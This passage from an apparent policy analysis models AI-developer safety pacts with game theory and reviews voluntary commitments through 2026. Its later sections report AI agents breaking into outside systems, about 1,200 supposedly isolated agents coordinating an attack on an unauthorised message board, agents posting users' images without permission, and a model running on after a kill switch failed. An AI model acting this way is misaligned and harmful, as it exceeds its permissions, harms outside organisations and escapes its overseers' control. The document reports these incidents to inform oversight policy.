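One explanation is that members think further ahead than the model assumes. In the table, a developer that leaves the pact of six expects the other five to stay together, but each of them could also gain by leaving. Suppose that developers can leave but never return, and that everyone foresees what will follow. A pact of five or four would then shrink to three, so a member of the full pact would stay, because it earns 10 now and would earn only 9 as an outsider beside three members. Harstad describes models of climate treaties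 in which such foresight sustains groups of 5, 8, 13 or 20 countries. For six developers, the advantage of staying is small, and it disappears if the pact takes long to shrink, because the first to leave would earn 15 and then 12 in the meantime.

### Penalties and minimum participation clauses

A member of the full pact gains 5 by leaving, so a penalty on outsiders of more than 5 makes full membership stable. With a penalty of 6, a developer that left would earn 9 instead of 10. The same penalty would make a pact of three grow, because an outsider would earn 9 − 6 = 3 but could earn 4 by joining. A penalty of 4 would achieve nothing, because outsiders would still earn more than they could by joining.

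The penalty also deters members from cheating. A member can gain no more by cheating than by leaving, so Barrett concluded that an agreement that deters free riders gets compliance "free of charge". But he assumed that everyone can see what everyone else does, and a secret training run would break that assumption.

Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. When the sixth developer joins, each of the other five gains 3. If each of them would lose more than 3 by punishing it, they would be better off leaving it alone.

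A clause that voids the whole pact if anyone leaves is a believable threat only in a pact of three, where the two left behind would lose by continuing. In a pact of six, nobody would leave if everyone believed the threat, because leaving would cut a developer's earnings from 10 to 0. But once one had left, the other five would earn 7 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, and they could quickly sign a new pact.

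A minimum participation clause lets an agreement take effect only once a stated number or set of parties has joined. If the six developers set the minimum at six, they would have the same trouble, because five willing signatories would rather start without the sixth. Barrett pointed out that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which he took as a sign that the clauses usually help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riding.

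Coordination can still matter a great deal when penalties grow with membership. Suppose that every member closes its market to outsiders, and each closed market reduces an outsider's earnings by 1.5. When a pact has three members, the penalty is 4.5, which is too small to attract a fourth. When it has five, the penalty is 7.5, and a sixth developer joins because it would earn 10 inside the pact and 7.5 outside. Pacts of three and six are therefore both stable, and the developers could easily get stuck at three. They can get past three if the pact includes a clause that it takes effect only once five have signed. If four have signed, a fifth developer gets 7 by signing and nothing by refusing, and once the pact is in effect no member wants to leave.

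### Climate clubs and the Montreal Protocol

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) tested penalties of this kind in a simulation. He divided the world into 15 regions and let each decide whether to join a club whose members would keep the price of carbon emissions above an agreed minimum. Members charged a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. A large coalition formed and held with even a small tariff, whereas the only coalitions that were stable without one did very little to cut emissions. Clubs with a higher minimum carbon price needed a larger tariff.

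In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Nordhaus blamed free riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty that "died a quiet death" at the end of 2012. Kyoto had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. Its minimum participation clause required 55 countries to join, including enough rich countries to account for 55% of rich countries' emissions. The clause got the treaty started in 2005 but didn't prevent Canada from withdrawing in 2011.

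The simulation is evidence about incentives, but no government had to impose a tariff on a friend or face one in return. The penalty would cost members more if outsiders retaliated. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, also argued that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. More than one outcome can be stable in such a game, as with the six developers, and countries may settle on a poor one.

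In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, 24 countries agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member later ratified the treaty, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 parties that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and *Earth stewardship* attributes the treaty's success partly to this threat.

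It is hard to say how much credit the trade restrictions deserve. Barrett thought a ban was worth so much more to industrial countries than it cost that each would have wanted one even if no other country had joined. That would make them like developers with a private benefit above 8. The restrictions mattered more for poorer countries, which also received money to help them switch to other chemicals, and for stopping factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. Montreal therefore shows that a modest penalty can bring the remaining members into a coalition whose core members already want to act, but it is much weaker evidence that penalties can hold together rivals who would all prefer to leave.

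In slides for a later talk, Barrett (2016) called the international system "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination". He considered the Montreal Protocol the best climate agreement so far, since the CFCs it restricts also warm the planet. He advised negotiators to seek agreements that countries would want to join once enough others had. An AI club that followed this advice would need to offer something outsiders value as much as trade, such as access to chips or customers.

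### Repeated dealings and late detection

Developers deal with one another for years, so one that breaks a promise can lose its rivals' future cooperation. Suppose the six developers choose each month whether to take the precaution. They all take it until someone skips it, and after that nobody takes it again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim. Let the discount factor, δ, be the value today of a payoff of 1 received next month.

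A developer that keeps its promise earns 10 a month forever, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) today. If the others notice a breach at once, a cheat earns 15 for one month and then nothing. Keeping the promise is at least as good when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15,

which means that δ must be at least one third. If the others need six months to notice, the cheat earns 15 in each of those months. The condition becomes

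10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15(1 − δ⁶)/(1 − δ),

so δ⁶ must be at least one third, and δ at least about 0.83.

Patchy monitoring also makes an agreement harder to sustain. If inspectors catch a one-month breach with probability *q*, and an undetected cheat goes back to cooperating, the agreement holds when *q*δ/(1 − δ) ≥ ½. The required discount factor rises to two thirds if inspectors catch one breach in four, and to 0.83 if they catch one in ten, the same as with a six-month delay. Harstad derives a similar condition for climate treaties and concludes that better monitoring allows members to agree on deeper cuts.

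The discount factor δ depends on both how much a company values next month's profit and how likely it is that there will be a next month to cooperate in. Most companies value next month's profit at about 99% of this month's, which alone would put δ well above 0.83. But if each month brings a 20% chance that someone wins the race for good, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. The promise would then hold if a breach were detected instantly, but fail if detection took six months.

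Cheating may also help a company win the race. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 100, and a breach that goes unnoticed for six months is worth about 70. If the breach also gives the company a 10% chance of a decisive lead, cheating is the better choice once that lead is worth more than about 300. A company that expects the winner to control the most valuable technology in history could easily value the lead above that.

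These calculations rely on a threat that the developers might not carry out. After a breach, Grim requires all six to give up 10 a month forever, though they could meet the next day and start again. Barrett therefore looked for a punishment that the victims would want to impose. Under his preferred strategy, Getting-Even, the cheat makes amends by taking the precaution alone for a month while the others skip it. In a group of three, each of the other two earns 3 during that month, compared with 1 if they forgave the cheat immediately, so they prefer to punish. In a group of six, the other five would also earn 3 each, but forgiveness would bring them 10. They would forgive, and a developer that knew this would cheat again. This brings back the limit of three, however patient the developers are.

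A pact of six would do better with a punishment that hurts only the cheat. The other members could keep taking the precaution but shut the cheat out of something valuable, such as shared research or warnings about new attacks.

### Models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with no agreement. Each team has an ability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. That team's safety level is the chance that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

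When nobody knows how capable any team is, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1.5 and full enmity, two teams would each choose 0.75 and face a 25% chance of disaster, while six would each choose 0.25 and face a 75% chance. Halving the enmity among the six would lower their chance of disaster to 50%. More teams usually made the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues favoured merging projects and building trust between teams.

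They also found that information can be harmful, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety work to stay in front. If every team knew the others' abilities, the chance of disaster in this example would rise from 25% to 52% for two teams and from 75% to 79% for six.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits permanently. If each firm can hide its progress until release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

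The two results are consistent because the firms use the information differently. In the earlier model, teams that have agreed on nothing use it to decide how much safety to give up. In the later one, a firm can slow down in return for its rival's restraint, and needs to see that the rival has slowed. A pact could therefore benefit from inspectors who confirm that each member is complying but reveal as little as possible about its models' capabilities.

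Fudenberg and Koh also asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government help. When danger is low, both firms race. When it is high, pacing can last but all-out racing can't. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour restraint. Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, and safety research could keep up with half that speed. By their formula, pacing together is worth more to the firms than racing together only if racing carries at least about a 5% chance of disaster each year. Society might want to slow down at a much lower risk, because the firms in the model ignore harm to anyone else.

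The middle range matters for the six developers too. In their example, each precaution is worth 3 regardless of how many others are taken, but safety work may be worth more when rivals are also careful. Suppose, as in the earlier accident example, that careful work cuts each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 1%. Suppose also that every developer loses 100 in any catastrophe and gives up 10 to work carefully. If the other five are careless, one developer's careful work lowers the overall chance of catastrophe by about 6 percentage points. This reduces its expected loss by about 6, less than the 10 it gives up. If the other five are careful, the same work lowers the chance by about 18 points and is well worth doing. Careful work becomes worthwhile once at least three rivals are careful. Developers in this position need to be confident that enough of their rivals will be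 careful, and a public agreement with good monitoring could give them that confidence without any penalty.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) assigns two countries payoffs of this friendlier kind, in which each gets 5 if neither races, while one that races alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Racing against a rival that holds back is a mistake under these payoffs, because even the winner might lose control of its AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Both arguments depend on governments believing that winning the race is dangerous. A government that expects to control what it builds will value racing alone above 5, which brings back the original dilemma.

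Even two countries that would both gain from a pause need time to react if one of them cheats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a leader and a follower six months behind it. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors expose the cheating in time, the other country resumes racing and the cheater's payoff falls to 1. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Fairly weak inspection can deter cheating, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because at that threshold a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

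The time inspectors have to detect cheating shrinks during the pause. At the start, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because both countries keep adding chips, after two years it would need less than six. Faster detection costs more, and eventually inspections would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, that happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

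These dates come from invented payoffs, so they are not reliable as forecasts. The mechanism is more believable, and it suggests that a treaty that stops training but lets data centres grow will become harder to enforce each year. It also suggests that equal computing power would help less than one might expect, because the follower could then catch up with the leader in 4.4 months and the two countries would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

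*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares possible agreements between two blocs by how much the first to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. The smaller the improvement, the more stable the agreement. A few laboratories can spot one another's violations more easily, but the parties to each deal still have to pay for its verification, as *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) points out.

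### Breadth, depth and easy promises

Countries comply with most of the treaties they sign, even though few treaties contain penalties. The legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes took this as evidence that penalties are largely unnecessary. They thought that countries complied mainly because of a general norm of keeping agreements, and that governments rarely used sanctions even when a treaty allowed them.

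Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that governments usually comply with treaties. But in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* they argued that compliance is often high because treaties ask governments for little more than they would have done anyway. How much a treaty requires its members to change is much harder to measure than how often they breach it, because one has to estimate what they would have done without it.

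Barrett showed that both sides could be partly right. In the pact model, every member keeps its word, as the Chayeses would expect, but the norm of keeping promises doesn't oblige developers to join, and only three of the six do.

Weakening a rule, the usual way to attract more members, may not work among equals. Suppose the six developers halve the precaution, so that each member's precaution costs it 4 and gives each of the six a benefit of 1.5. It still takes three members to make acting worthwhile, and a fourth developer still does better outside. The milder rule therefore gains no members and provides half as much safety.

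The milder rule, which requires half the full precaution, works much better with a penalty. A developer gains only 2.5 by leaving a pact with this rule, so a penalty of 3 would bring in all six developers, although it is too weak to hold them to the full precaution. Six developers taking half the precaution provide as much safety as three taking all of it, and the six share the burden equally. With a penalty of 4, the pact could require three-quarters of the full precaution from everyone and provide 50% more safety than the pact of three. A body with weak penalties may therefore do better with a moderate rule that covers every developer than with a strict one that covers a few, and it can tighten the rule as its penalties grow.

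Harstad describes climate negotiations as moving from narrow and deep to broad and shallow. Under Kyoto, 37 countries ended up with binding targets. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, which choose their own targets and have no legal duty to meet them. If some countries are eager and others reluctant, a shallow agreement is the better choice when it brings in many more countries and gives up little depth. A treaty can also require more of the eager countries than of the reluctant ones. For AI, this might mean full outside audits for the leading developers and only incident reports from the rest, provided the lighter rules don't let the rest overtake the leaders.

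### Unequal developers and uncertain payoffs

Developers are unequal in practice, which can help or hurt an agreement. A leader with much to lose from an accident may take the precaution even if its rivals don't. But the delay this causes may ruin a developer that is far behind, because it needs a new model to attract investors.

Side payments can sometimes persuade a developer to join when it would earn more by staying out. Suppose that five developers have already joined, and the precaution would cost the sixth 12 instead of 8. The sixth would earn 6 inside the pact and 15 outside. If the other five each paid it 2, it would earn 16 by joining, and each of them would keep 8, one more than if it stayed out. Payments work best when one party has an obvious claim to them. If all six had the same costs, each would have a reason to hold out for payment. The developers would also have to explain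 to a competition regulator why they were paying a rival to delay a product.

The model also assumes that everyone knows and accepts the numbers. Suppose five developers think each precaution is worth 3, and the sixth thinks it is worth 1. The sixth would then expect to end up with 6 − 8 = −2 even if everyone joined the pact. Better evidence about the danger might change its mind. A penalty might also persuade it to join, but the penalty would have to exceed the 7 it expects to gain by staying out while the other five join. An outsider can't easily tell a developer with honest doubts from one that wants a free ride, since both will say that the risk is exaggerated.

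Uncertainty also makes it hard to decide how long an agreement should last. A short one lets the parties revise their rules as they learn more about the danger, but Harstad warns that it can discourage investment. A country that builds a lot of clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so it can expect the others to demand larger cuts from it in the next round of talks. Similarly, a developer would have less reason to look for a cheap way to test its models if finding one might mean having to accept more tests than its rivals when the pact was renewed.

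## Whether voluntary AI safety commitments have been kept

Models of pacts usually assume that members keep their word, or that other members will notice when they don't. AI developers have made written safety promises to governments since July 2023, so researchers can now check both assumptions against what the companies did. The promises range from general statements of good intent to a pledge to stop work under stated conditions.

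### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect the trained parameters (weights) of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The three-page text didn't define what would count as keeping a promise, and the White House set up no way to check.

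In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

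The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, and Anthropic second with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps to market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

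Companies scored lowest on securing their model weights. The average was 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir scored zero, as in the paper's list of companies with no points, or full marks, as in its results table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies earned no points. Some of them barely develop their own models, and describing defences in detail may help attackers. The highest average, 92% for labelling AI-generated content, is also misleading because half the companies made no audio or visual models and got most of their points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

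The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Forum membership may not explain the gap, because the members are also large companies with plenty of staff to write safety documents, and several commitments suit frontier developers better than firms like Adobe or Salesforce. Signing early doesn't seem to explain much either. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, below the 45% average of the companies that joined two months later.

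A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so some may have done more than their scores suggest. But Wang and colleagues accepted the claims in companies' documents as true and gave credit for small steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The true rate of compliance could therefore be higher or lower than 53%.

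### The Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more joined later. Each would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Each company chose its own thresholds and could judge for itself whether a model had crossed them.

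Shortly after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 published frameworks, one of them a draft from xAI. By May 2025 there were 12, and the number of signatories with a full framework did not rise after that. In December 2025 METR still listed six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, had therefore not fully kept the promise.

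The deadline seems to have changed what companies did. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the 12 or so frameworks in 2025. Combined with METR's counts, this means about six appeared in the first three months of that year, around the time of the French summit. Voluntary promises probably work best when they set a single visible task with a deadline. But companies that missed this deadline faced no penalty, and hardly any caught up afterwards.

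Some companies published a framework but did not keep the whole promise. Soon after the deadline, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found that most of the original 16 signatories had missed at least one component, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta and xAI were among them, though both had published something.

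*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 frameworks on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The frameworks scored low, which Stelling and colleagues said may be natural for a young field judged by standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. More seriously, they found that the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

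An outside reviewer with access to internal records could answer some of those questions. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had promised to commission such reviews by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), and a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI models also mentioned them. But a reviewer can only compare a company's conduct with what its framework requires, so a company with a vague framework would pass easily.

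The promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous has barely been tested. The closest public test came in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold in its framework. OpenAI slowed its work, tightened security and released the model in September. This counts in favour of voluntary frameworks, because the precautions were expensive and a rival was not taking the same ones. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were good enough.

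### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In early 2026, Anthropic dropped a pause pledge that was more demanding than most of its competitors' promises. The pledge was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

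Anthropic changed its policy publicly instead of secretly breaking it, which in the pact models counts as leaving rather than cheating. The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company explains them publicly, according to ETO's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The difference between leaving and cheating may not matter much to anyone who had relied on the pledge, since a promise that a company can withdraw whenever it becomes burdensome gives rivals little reason to slow down too.

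The new condition also removes the pause when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues, in their model of an AI race, expected developers to cut the most safety work. But the old pledge could have made Anthropic fall behind the frontier without making anyone else more careful, so there was a reasonable argument for dropping it.

Later that year, Anthropic paused some training in the summer and delayed pretraining its next flagship model in November, though no pledge required either. Companies can evidently show restraint without a pledge, as well as break pledges they have made. But Anthropic chose the timing and length of these delays, whereas a pledge is meant to hold a company to a pause it would rather avoid.

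### The White House Accord and the Paris call

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Under it, each company should have four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
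2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord has no penalties, and the newsletter AI Central found no named auditors or deadlines in its 308 words. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies don't have to use a common auditor or testing method, so one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's. The companies did agree to meet regularly to work out standards. According to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police".

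AI Central argues that every frontier developer already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. If so, we would learn very little from perfect compliance with the accord, for the reason Downs and colleagues gave about shallow treaties. AI Central also suspects a plan to shut out smaller competitors, because the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four layers into law, in which case the signatories would have written rules they already met. A more charitable reading is that the accord publicly commits companies to outside audits, which journalists and legislators can then ask about.

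The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil society groups, including SaferAI, which had given the Seoul frameworks their low grades.

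ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes a more detailed set of promises than the American one. Companies promised outside testing and shutdown mechanisms. Signatories would also build a common framework for testing models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and collect them in a public repository. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. But the French presidency specified no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

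Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments didn't sign the call, BetaKit noted. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the video conference that launched it but weren't among the first signatories. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also took part in the conference. According to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, no official EU representative was on the list of participants, although EU members make many of their rules together.

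Only two companies have signed all four pledges. The table shows some of the best-known signatories, and for the Paris call it includes only those that signed on the first day.

| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, September 2026 | Paris call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
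| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | No | Yes | No | No |

Mistral joined the Paris call although METR's December 2025 list still showed it without the framework it had promised in Seoul. Signing evidently requires so little of a company that it can make a new commitment before fulfilling an earlier one.

It is early to judge either of the 2026 texts. Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators by November, which fits the third layer of the accord, but it had promised to do so before the accord existed. Macron's later count of 18 heads of state and government shows that the Paris call is gaining supporters, but not whether it is being carried out. The call's promise of a public repository will be the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the repository exists and whose results are in it.

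The promise about shutting systems down will be harder to judge, because a company could have a shutdown mechanism, as the Paris call requires, and still find that it doesn't work. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September, and the model it was meant to stop ran for more than two hours until engineers intervened by hand.

### How breaches come to light

None of the four pledges provided for inspectors, so the public depends on developers, or those harmed, to report developers' failures. Several developers' agents entered outside systems in 2026, and three of these incidents have dates that allow a comparison.

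| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese |

The quickest disclosure came from a victim, Hugging Face, which announced the attack within days. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). As a technology company, Hugging Face has engineers who can recognize an intrusion, but a hospital or a small business might not have noticed the attack.

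The other two disclosures took much longer. At least 12 weeks passed between the Medicare entry and Albanese's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of Anthropic's breaches to April, at least 13 weeks before the company made them public. These gaps include both the time taken to discover an incident and the time taken to disclose it. Better monitoring shortens the time to discovery, but a legal reporting deadline can shorten only the time after it, because the deadline usually runs from the day a developer discovers the incident.

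A three-month delay in detection would make a pact harder to sustain. In the earlier example of six developers, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.69 (because δ³ ≥ ⅓), up from 0.33 with instant detection. A deliberate breach may take longer than three months to detect, because these agents' developers hadn't meant them to break in and had no plan to hide it.

Developers sometimes don't know what their own systems are doing. OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public hosting sites without the company's knowledge, according to AI Central. Axios, as cited by Fladgate, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. Days after Albanese's announcement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also got into American government websites. Google and Meta confirmed their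 own containment failures that month.

These numbers can't show which developer is the most careless, because companies that monitor their agents closely find more incidents, and those that report what they find look worse than those that don't. Customers or regulators who punish developers for the number of incidents they disclose may therefore reward poor monitoring.

A government investigation avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on a company's willingness to talk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is examining how OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers contained their agents and disclosed the incidents. According to AI Central, the FTC plans to demand documents and compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, and from METR, which audited several of the incidents.

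### What embedded evaluators have seen

Embedded evaluators could shorten the wait, because they might see an incident in a developer's records before a victim reports it. So far, outside experts have mostly had access for a single project, such as METR's study of Anthropic's rate of progress. METR investigated OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

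That is far more detail than outsiders usually get about a company's internal tests, and it shows what a capable evaluator can do with access. But the investigation came after the damage. An evaluator inside OpenAI in July would have needed permission to read the agents' messages as they appeared, and enough time or software to sort through them. The continuing access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would come closer to allowing this, but according to Mowshowitz, neither company has fully granted it.

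A developer can also withdraw access that it gave voluntarily, and testing by one government doesn't guarantee testing by another or testing of the next model. Anthropic was one of only two companies that Wang and colleagues gave a point for sharing information with the government, yet it later withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a legally binding agreement to give each other access to their commercial models and stress-test them for weaknesses. Both would guarantee not to keep the other's data. If they sign it, either company could sue the other for breaking it, which no government can do over the Paris call. Rivals also have the skills to find problems and a good reason to look hard. However, the agreement would cover only models that are already on sale, so it wouldn't have caught the agents that broke into Hugging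 Face. Elon Musk has proposed that competing developers test one another's models before release, which would catch problems earlier but give rivals an early look at each other's products.

### Vague, costly or unchecked promises

A company may break a promise because the wording was vague, because keeping it was costly, or because no one could check, and each cause needs a different remedy.

Vagueness explains part of the poor record on the White House commitments. Two researchers who had studied the text closely still disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, and it is unclear how much a company must do to "protect children" or "advance privacy". The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched in December 2026, are also vague. Under them, developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National. Clearer wording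 would help, and a voluntary coalition can write it as well as a government can.

The best explanation for Anthropic dropping its pledge is that keeping it would have put the company at a disadvantage to its competitors, whose progress it gave as a reason for the change. The wording was already clear enough to constrain the company, and more precise language would have made the pledge even harder to keep. Anthropic would have needed some assurance that its rivals would pause too, or a penalty large enough to outweigh what it would lose by pausing alone.

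Outsiders had no good way to check whether companies kept their promises to secure model weights. A company with excellent defences and one with almost none could publish the same two-sentence description of their security and receive the same score. An inspector with access would help more here than new rules or larger fines.

The eight companies that fell short of their Seoul commitments don't fit any of these explanations well. The promise to publish a framework was clear, writing one costs little compared with training a frontier model, and anyone could see who hadn't published. Some of the eight may have thought their models weren't dangerous enough to need a framework. A simpler explanation is that missing the deadline had no consequences, and transparency doesn't work unless someone is prepared to act on what it reveals.

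The causes also overlap. A company that expects a promise to become burdensome has a motive to word it loosely and resist outside inspection. An outsider reading a vague promise can't easily tell whether the company worded it carelessly or kept it vague as a precaution.

This record does not show whether binding rules would have worked better, because no comparable set of frontier developers was legally bound by the same duties from 2023 to 2025. When California's law took effect in January 2026, it applied to OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers that had already made the voluntary promises. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that there was little evidence yet on the strengths and weaknesses of voluntary and mandatory approaches, because most of the policies were so new.

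Comparing those companies before and after the law would also be misleading, because their models became much more capable in the meantime. Their agents broke into outside systems in 2026, while the law was in force, but the law did not cause the break-ins. Researchers could instead compare developers just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million with those just below it, though for now there are probably too few companies on either side to show much.

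## What a body can use to make developers comply

Anthropic probably gave up its pause pledge because keeping it would have hurt the company more than dropping it. A body can change that if it has leverage, meaning anything it can grant or withhold that makes complying worth more to a developer than breaking the rules. Governments have a good deal of leverage over AI companies, but so do chipmakers, cloud providers, insurers and the companies' own employees.

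### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. The American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments can therefore each interrupt the supply. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Japan and the Netherlands also restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023.

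In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the American chip controls a major contributor to the country's lead in AI. He competes with Chinese developers, so he has a stake in the controls. But Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said much the same in 2024, when he said his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. DeepSeek still trained its V3 model that year on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American limits.

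Export controls can evidently slow another country's developers, but nobody has shown that they can make those developers more careful. The American controls don't depend on how safely a Chinese company behaves, so it can't get chips by following a safety norm. Amodei's proposal would come closer to rewarding compliance. Democracies would share chips and chip-making machines with one another, deny them to outsiders, and admit other countries that met the group's standards. He describes MATCH and OVERWATCH, two bills before Congress, as a good first step towards tighter controls.

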